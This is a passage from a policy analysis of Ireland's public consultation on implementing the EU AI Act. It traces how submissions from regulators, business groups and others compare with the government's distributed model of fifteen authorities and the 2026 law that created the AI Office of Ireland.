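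Much of what small firms requested, such as templates, plain guidance and cheap advice, would make the law easier to obey without weakening anyone's rights. Respondents' experience with the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, suggests that some of the burden may also fade. Shona D'Arcy of EIT Health, the health innovation network, said the GDPR had seemed too burdensome at first but was now routine. Energia disagreed and listed continuing problems, including vague guidance and a shortage of skills.

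### Overlapping EU laws

Coimisiún na Meán, the media regulator, considered the Digital Services Act the law in its field most closely linked to the AI Act. Under that law, very large platforms and search engines must assess and reduce risks to society, such as disinformation during elections. Coimisiún na Meán explained that an AI model that meets those duties is generally treated as meeting the AI Act's equivalent ones, unless a significant new risk appears. It also thought regulators under the two laws could share what they learn from companies' assessments of risks to fundamental rights.

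The boundaries are less clear for recommender systems, which choose what users see next. Coimisiún na Meán thought the AI Act might ban some or treat them as high-risk, depending on how they work. Farries and colleagues put them in the minimal-risk category. Companies would be safer planning around Coimisiún na Meán's reading, because the Act classifies systems partly by use and one recommender can serve very different purposes.

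Chambers Ireland said it may be unclear who is liable when a platform's built-in AI tool substantially changes a user's post. It said the Digital Services Act does not account for this and asked the Commission for detailed guidance.

The Central Bank raised a similar problem with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets rules for how financial firms manage technology failures and outside suppliers. Both DORA and the AI Act may apply when a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a software company. The Central Bank told the Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment that it was unclear which law governed oversight of the supplier, especially if the supplier was important enough to need additional supervision under DORA.

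It was also unclear whether some of this software counted as an AI system. Lenders have used predictive models for decades, and the definition could determine whether an old credit-scoring formula has to meet the Act's high-risk requirements. Khoo feared that even logic in a spreadsheet might be covered. The Central Bank said the Act's scope in finance depended on this definition, yet the Commission had given no date for its guidelines on it. The first bans were due to apply in February 2025, so firms risked having to obey them before they knew which software the Act covered.

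Medical device companies test new devices on patients to collect the evidence they need for a CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. MedTech Europe, their trade association, worried that the AI Act might require a CE mark before those tests could start. It asked for an exemption for devices under test, provided that companies protected patients' safety and rights.

Ireland could not settle most of these questions alone, but it could make its own regulators work together. Ibec wanted a legal duty to cooperate, a review of overlapping laws and a work programme published each year by the existing group of digital regulators. The American Chamber of Commerce asked for a "phase of reflection" on digital regulation. That would have given companies time to adjust but would not by itself have resolved any of the overlaps.

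Ireland had even less control over copyright. Coimisiún na Meán said developers might be training AI on the work of journalists, broadcasters and artists without permission. Ibec was more concerned about the Act's requirement that developers publish a summary of their training material. It wanted trade secrets protected and said no company could practically summarise everything it had taken from the open web. The Commission is responsible for enforcing this requirement because it applies to general-purpose models.

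### Money and skilled staff

Almost everyone who discussed resources wanted regulators to have more money and better-qualified staff. Chambers Ireland asked for a proper recruitment budget, and the American Chamber of Commerce wanted the government to earmark funds and publish how it allocated them. Farries and colleagues warned that even one or two authorities would struggle to find permanent experts in every field the Act requires. Companies also stood to benefit from better staffing, because an understaffed regulator is likely to be slow to answer their questions.

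Low pay could make new posts hard to fill. ComReg said that public-sector pay scales appeared too low to recruit scarce digital specialists in large numbers, and that regulators were also struggling to keep lawyers and economists. Coimisiún na Meán asked the Department to consider what pay would attract the right people.

ComReg used a recent EU cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, to show how costs can exceed expectations. The European Commission had estimated that national authorities would need 20% to 30% more resources under the law. An Irish official called the 30% figure a minimum, because Ireland would have to supervise, on behalf of the whole EU, the companies based there.

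Respondents said much less about who should pay for enforcement. ComReg suggested that if it had to regulate AI in radio equipment, it would need something like a new levy to remain independent. A levy on companies would add to the costs business groups wanted to keep down, while taxpayer funding would make the regulator dependent on the government's annual budget.

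## How the government chose, and what the consultation changed

In October 2024, three months after the consultation closed, the government named its nine fundamental rights bodies. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing for members of the Oireachtas (the Irish parliament), lists them as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission, the Data Protection Commission, Coimisiún na Meán, the Environmental Protection Agency, the Electoral Commission and four ombudsmen (for public services, children, the Defence Forces, and financial services and pensions). Of the nine, only the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission and Coimisiún na Meán had responded to the consultation. Some respondents had raised the question of which bodies to name.

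### From 62 submissions to fifteen authorities

The Department's summary report on the submissions is undated. It describes the Act as already in force, so the Department finished it after 1 August 2024. The Department probably finished it before March 2025, because it describes officials as still designing their proposal.

The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment found "mixed preference" and no clear consensus on the regulatory model. It said "many" respondents suggested a hybrid, in which a central body coordinates sector authorities, but it did not say how many. It also treated the hybrid as a single idea. One of the two versions Ibec described fits the Department's definition, but the American Chamber of Commerce's does not, because its central body would enforce the Act itself. If the Department counted both as hybrids, it overstated support for a body that only coordinates.

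On 4 March 2025 the government approved a distributed model, as Peter Burke, the Minister for Enterprise, had recommended. The government named eight authorities: the Central Bank, ComReg, the Commission for Railway Regulation, the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission, the Data Protection Commission, the Health and Safety Authority, the Health Products Regulatory Authority and the Marine Survey Office. It promised to name more later, along with a lead regulator to coordinate enforcement.

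Regulations published on 29 July 2025, four days before the EU deadline, gave these eight designations legal force and also designated the Minister for Enterprise and the Minister for Transport. ComReg became both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority.

The government also agreed that July to add five more market surveillance authorities. A comparison of the lists shows that these were Coimisiún na Meán, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, the Health Service Executive, the National Transport Authority and the Workplace Relations Commission. Burke announced the resulting fifteen competent authorities on 16 September 2025 in the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *Ireland leads the way in EU AI regulation* (2025). Ireland was among the first six member states to reach this stage. The five designations apparently took longer to become law, since Lynch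 and Davis still described them as pending in June 2026.

In its September announcement, the government also promised a National AI Office by 2 August 2026. The office would coordinate the authorities, give them access to technical experts, act as the single point of contact and host a regulatory sandbox. Until then, the Department would be the point of contact, and a National AI Implementation Committee would bring the fifteen authorities together.

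### The 2026 Act

The government needed new legislation to create the office and give the authorities their powers. It sent an outline of the Bill to the Joint Committee on Enterprise, Tourism and Employment on 28 January 2026. The committee held hearings on four days between February and May, and ran its own public consultation, which asked how Ireland should regulate AI and what the new office should do.

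The government published the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill on 19 June, and the Dáil, the lower house, was due to start debating it on 24 June. The committee had still not published its report when Lynch and Davis finished their briefing on 23 June. They had planned a detailed comparison with other countries' systems but ran out of time.

The Bill then moved quickly. The Dáil passed it on 30 June and the Seanad, the upper house, held its first debate the next day, according to the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland (2026). President Catherine Connolly signed it on 21 July, about a month after publication. The Oireachtas made no amendments, which the law firm Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed into Law* (2026) calls "somewhat unusual".

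Almost all of the new law took effect on 31 July 2026, and the AI Office of Ireland (officially Oifig IS na hÉireann) came into being the same day. Its first chief executive is Paul Byrne, who came from the Medical Council and had earlier worked at the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, one of the fifteen authorities. The government had appointed a chairwoman and board by 5 August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

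By then the EU had given the authorities more time by postponing the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. National authorities could still enforce the bans and most of the transparency duties from 2 August, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Act Round-Up* (2026). Two more rules followed on 2 December: a duty to mark AI-generated content, and a ban on tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

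As of December 2026, the Office is four months old, and the high-risk rules that most concerned respondents are still a year away. The Irish legislation is also unfinished. In the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), ministers promised another Bill for the autumn, partly to reflect the Omnibus.

### A central office that coordinates

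In Ireland's hybrid model, the Office coordinates the authorities, helps them share information and supports their joint investigations, but does not enforce the Act itself. The authorities investigate companies, order them to correct breaches and prohibit systems. McCann FitzGerald's description of the Office as the "effective 'AI regulator' of Ireland" is therefore misleading.

The Office has a small part in deciding fines. Under the general procedure, a market surveillance authority takes its case to an independent adjudicator, who decides whether the company broke the rules and how much it should pay. The Office nominates the adjudicators and the minister appoints them. A company can appeal to the High Court. If it doesn't, the authority must still ask the court to confirm the decision before it takes effect.

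Adjudicators who hear cases from several regulators could provide some of the consistency that supporters of a single regulator wanted, but only in cases that go as far as a fine. Two important regulators also have separate systems. The Central Bank will use its existing sanctions procedure, and the Competition and Consumer Protection Commission will decide on fines itself.

The maker of the wireless alarm in the earlier example would therefore answer only to ComReg, unless it put the software into other regulated products. In that case, the Office could bring the regulators together in a cooperation forum that the new law provides for, but Lynch and Davis do not list overruling them among the Office's functions.

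### What respondents got

| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leave AI in finance to the financial supervisor | Central Bank | Granted |
| Give AI in products to a central authority | ComReg, Health and Safety Authority | Refused, and both must enforce the Act |
| Create a central body that enforces the Act with advice from sector regulators | American Chamber of Commerce | Refused |
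| Create a central body that only coordinates | Ibec (in one of its two versions), Erin Khoo | Granted |
| Let the notifying authority for medical devices cover the AI in them | MedTech Europe | Apparently granted, through the Health Products Regulatory Authority |
| Open a sandbox early | Chambers Ireland, American Chamber of Commerce and others | The Office must set one up, under regulations the minister may make |
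| Publish a catalogue of the AI that public bodies use | Derilinx | Not among the Office's listed functions |

Four of the fifteen authorities had sent public submissions: the Central Bank, Coimisiún na Meán, ComReg and the Health and Safety Authority. Coimisiún na Meán had not recommended a model. The other three had, but only the Central Bank got the model it wanted.

The Central Bank also seems to have got the legal "gateways" it wanted for exchanging confidential information. The new law amends the section of the Central Bank Act that restricts what the bank may disclose, to add a reference to the AI Act.

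The EU's Digital Omnibus may reduce the Health and Safety Authority's workload, because the Act's high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI-enabled machinery, which the authority inspects. The authority will still have to deal with AI in lifts and pressure equipment, and probably with AI in machinery under the machinery laws.

#### The expert pool

The government's main answer to the shortage of experts is a shared pool. The Office must help the authorities obtain technical, legal and regulatory expertise, and Lynch and Davis suggest this may be how Ireland intends to meet the Act's staffing requirement. The pool matters because even 25 staff, the Commission's highest estimate, would give each of the fifteen authorities fewer than two people.

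ComReg had already objected to a similar idea. In its submission, it said the Department had suggested a central group of experts who could be placed within other authorities, and it raised concerns about resources, independence and confidentiality. These concerns are understandable, because an expert on loan to ComReg might read a company's source code one month and work for another regulator the next. If two authorities needed the same expert at once, someone else would have to decide which case came first.

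The 2026 law deals with some of this. Disclosing confidential information without permission can lead to a fine of up to €250,000 or five years in prison. The minister can direct the Office to follow government policy in some of its work, but not in how it gives authorities access to experts. Resources remain the weak point, because the Office needs approval from two ministers to appoint staff and the law does not guarantee it enough experts to lend.

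#### The sandbox and complaints

Business groups wanted the sandbox early, but according to Lynch and Davis's timeline, the amended rules move the deadline for opening one from August 2026 to December 2027. The outline of the Bill would have let the Office issue its own guidelines for the sandbox and give small firms priority. The final version leaves the conditions to ministerial regulations and does not mention priority for small firms. Small firms should lose little, because the EU Act itself requires priority access for eligible ones. That requirement also meant Ireland could not fully meet the American Chamber of Commerce's request for sandbox access that did not depend on company size.

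European Movement had asked for clear ways to complain. Under the new law, people can complain to the market surveillance authorities, and the Office is the single point of contact for the public and the Commission. That should help people who don't know which of the fifteen authorities to approach. A complaint about recruitment software would presumably go to the Workplace Relations Commission. Who would deal with software that marks exams is less clear, since none of the fifteen specialises in education and the Department did not divide up the work in its announcement.

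The Office will also keep an AI register, but mainly of banned practices, serious incidents and high-risk systems used in critical infrastructure. It will probably not show which software a welfare office uses. Freedom of information law will be of limited help, because it covers only the Office's general administration.

### Why the government chose this model

The Department said the submissions were "feeding into" its proposal. It also had to consider the Act's default rules and its own talks with regulators and other departments.

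The default rules could explain the March 2025 list almost by themselves, so the government could have drawn up the same list without consulting the public. Six of the eight authorities already enforced product rules, the Central Bank supervised finance, and the Data Protection Commission met the stricter condition for policing and border control.

The defaults still left the government a choice. Spain, under the same EU law, set up a dedicated AI supervision agency that serves as a market surveillance authority and as the country's point of contact. Several of the five authorities that Ireland added in July 2025 also appear to cover areas where the Act names no default enforcer, such as employment and energy supply. The government could have created a new regulator for those areas, but it chose existing bodies there too.

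The Department gave a general reason for its choice. In the September 2025 announcement, it said that any new regulatory function must fit existing responsibilities and expertise and go into existing structures, to keep regulation coherent and efficient. In July 2026, it said that Ireland had chosen the distributed model to use its "existing regulatory experience". The Central Bank and EIT Health had made similar arguments in 2024, but the Department did not mention the consultation in either announcement. It could easily have held this principle before reading any submissions.

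Lynch and Davis could not find a regulatory impact analysis for the Bill, where a department would normally set out the costs and benefits of the alternatives. A published comparison of that kind might have settled the matter. In February 2025, the Department did publish a test of the EU Act's effects on small firms, in which it said that Irish legislation would neither add to nor alter companies' obligations. Ibec wanted this when it opposed "gold-plating", but it is weak evidence of Ibec's influence because Ireland had little freedom to change those obligations.

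The private talks probably mattered more than the public record shows. Eleven of the fifteen authorities sent no public submission. Two of them are ministers, and the government probably consulted the other nine before giving them new duties. ComReg's remark about the expert pool shows that the Department was discussing solutions with at least one regulator before it had read that regulator's submission. The pool therefore cannot be simply a response to the consultation, even though several respondents wanted one.

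The submissions may have had more influence on the creation of the Office. The EU Act does not require a national AI office, and a central coordinating body was the only structure that the Department said many respondents supported. But EU law did require a point of contact, coordination between authorities and a sandbox, so someone in Ireland had to do much of the Office's work. The Department could have kept that work, as it kept the role of point of contact until 2026. Respondents may have helped persuade the government to give these tasks to a separate body, but they do not seem to have changed who enforces the Act.

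### Criticism since the decision

Criticism in the Oireachtas has focused on whether the Office will be independent and well funded. The Joint Committee on AI said in a December 2025 interim report that the Office needed independence, resources and technical experts. The committee wanted to avoid conflicts of interest between the state's own use of AI and its support for regulators, according to eolas Magazine's *Enabling AI regulation*.

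The Health Service Executive is an example of this danger. It runs public hospitals and is now also a competent authority, so it may have to supervise systems it uses itself. An independent Office would not remove that conflict, because the Office cannot take over the case.

Rose Conway-Walsh of Sinn Féin, the main opposition party, welcomed the Bill but asked for independent funding, an independent office and stronger protection for workers, according to the speech summary in Videoparlament's *Rose Conway-Walsh* (2026). The Irish Times (2026) also drew attention to the number of regulators in an August editorial on the fifteen authorities, headlined "Ireland is spreading the burden widely".

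The government replies that the Office will be strong and independent and will keep the authorities consistent. The law supports this only in part. Under the law, the Office is independent in its work, and the minister cannot direct it on coordination, information-sharing, access to experts or fines. But the minister can direct how it promotes innovation and raises public awareness. Any direction must go before both houses of the Oireachtas, so the public would at least know about it. The minister also chose the first board, though later members will need a recommendation from the Public Appointments Service, which recruits for the state.

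The Joint Committee on AI also wanted Ireland to treat the EU Act as a "minimum baseline", but the government has not gone beyond it. The Anglo Celt's *Government introduces AI Bill* (2026) reports that Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, repeated in the Dáil that the Bill would not change companies' obligations. Conway-Walsh's request for stronger worker protection would therefore need separate legislation, as would most of what the Financial Services Union asked for in 2024.
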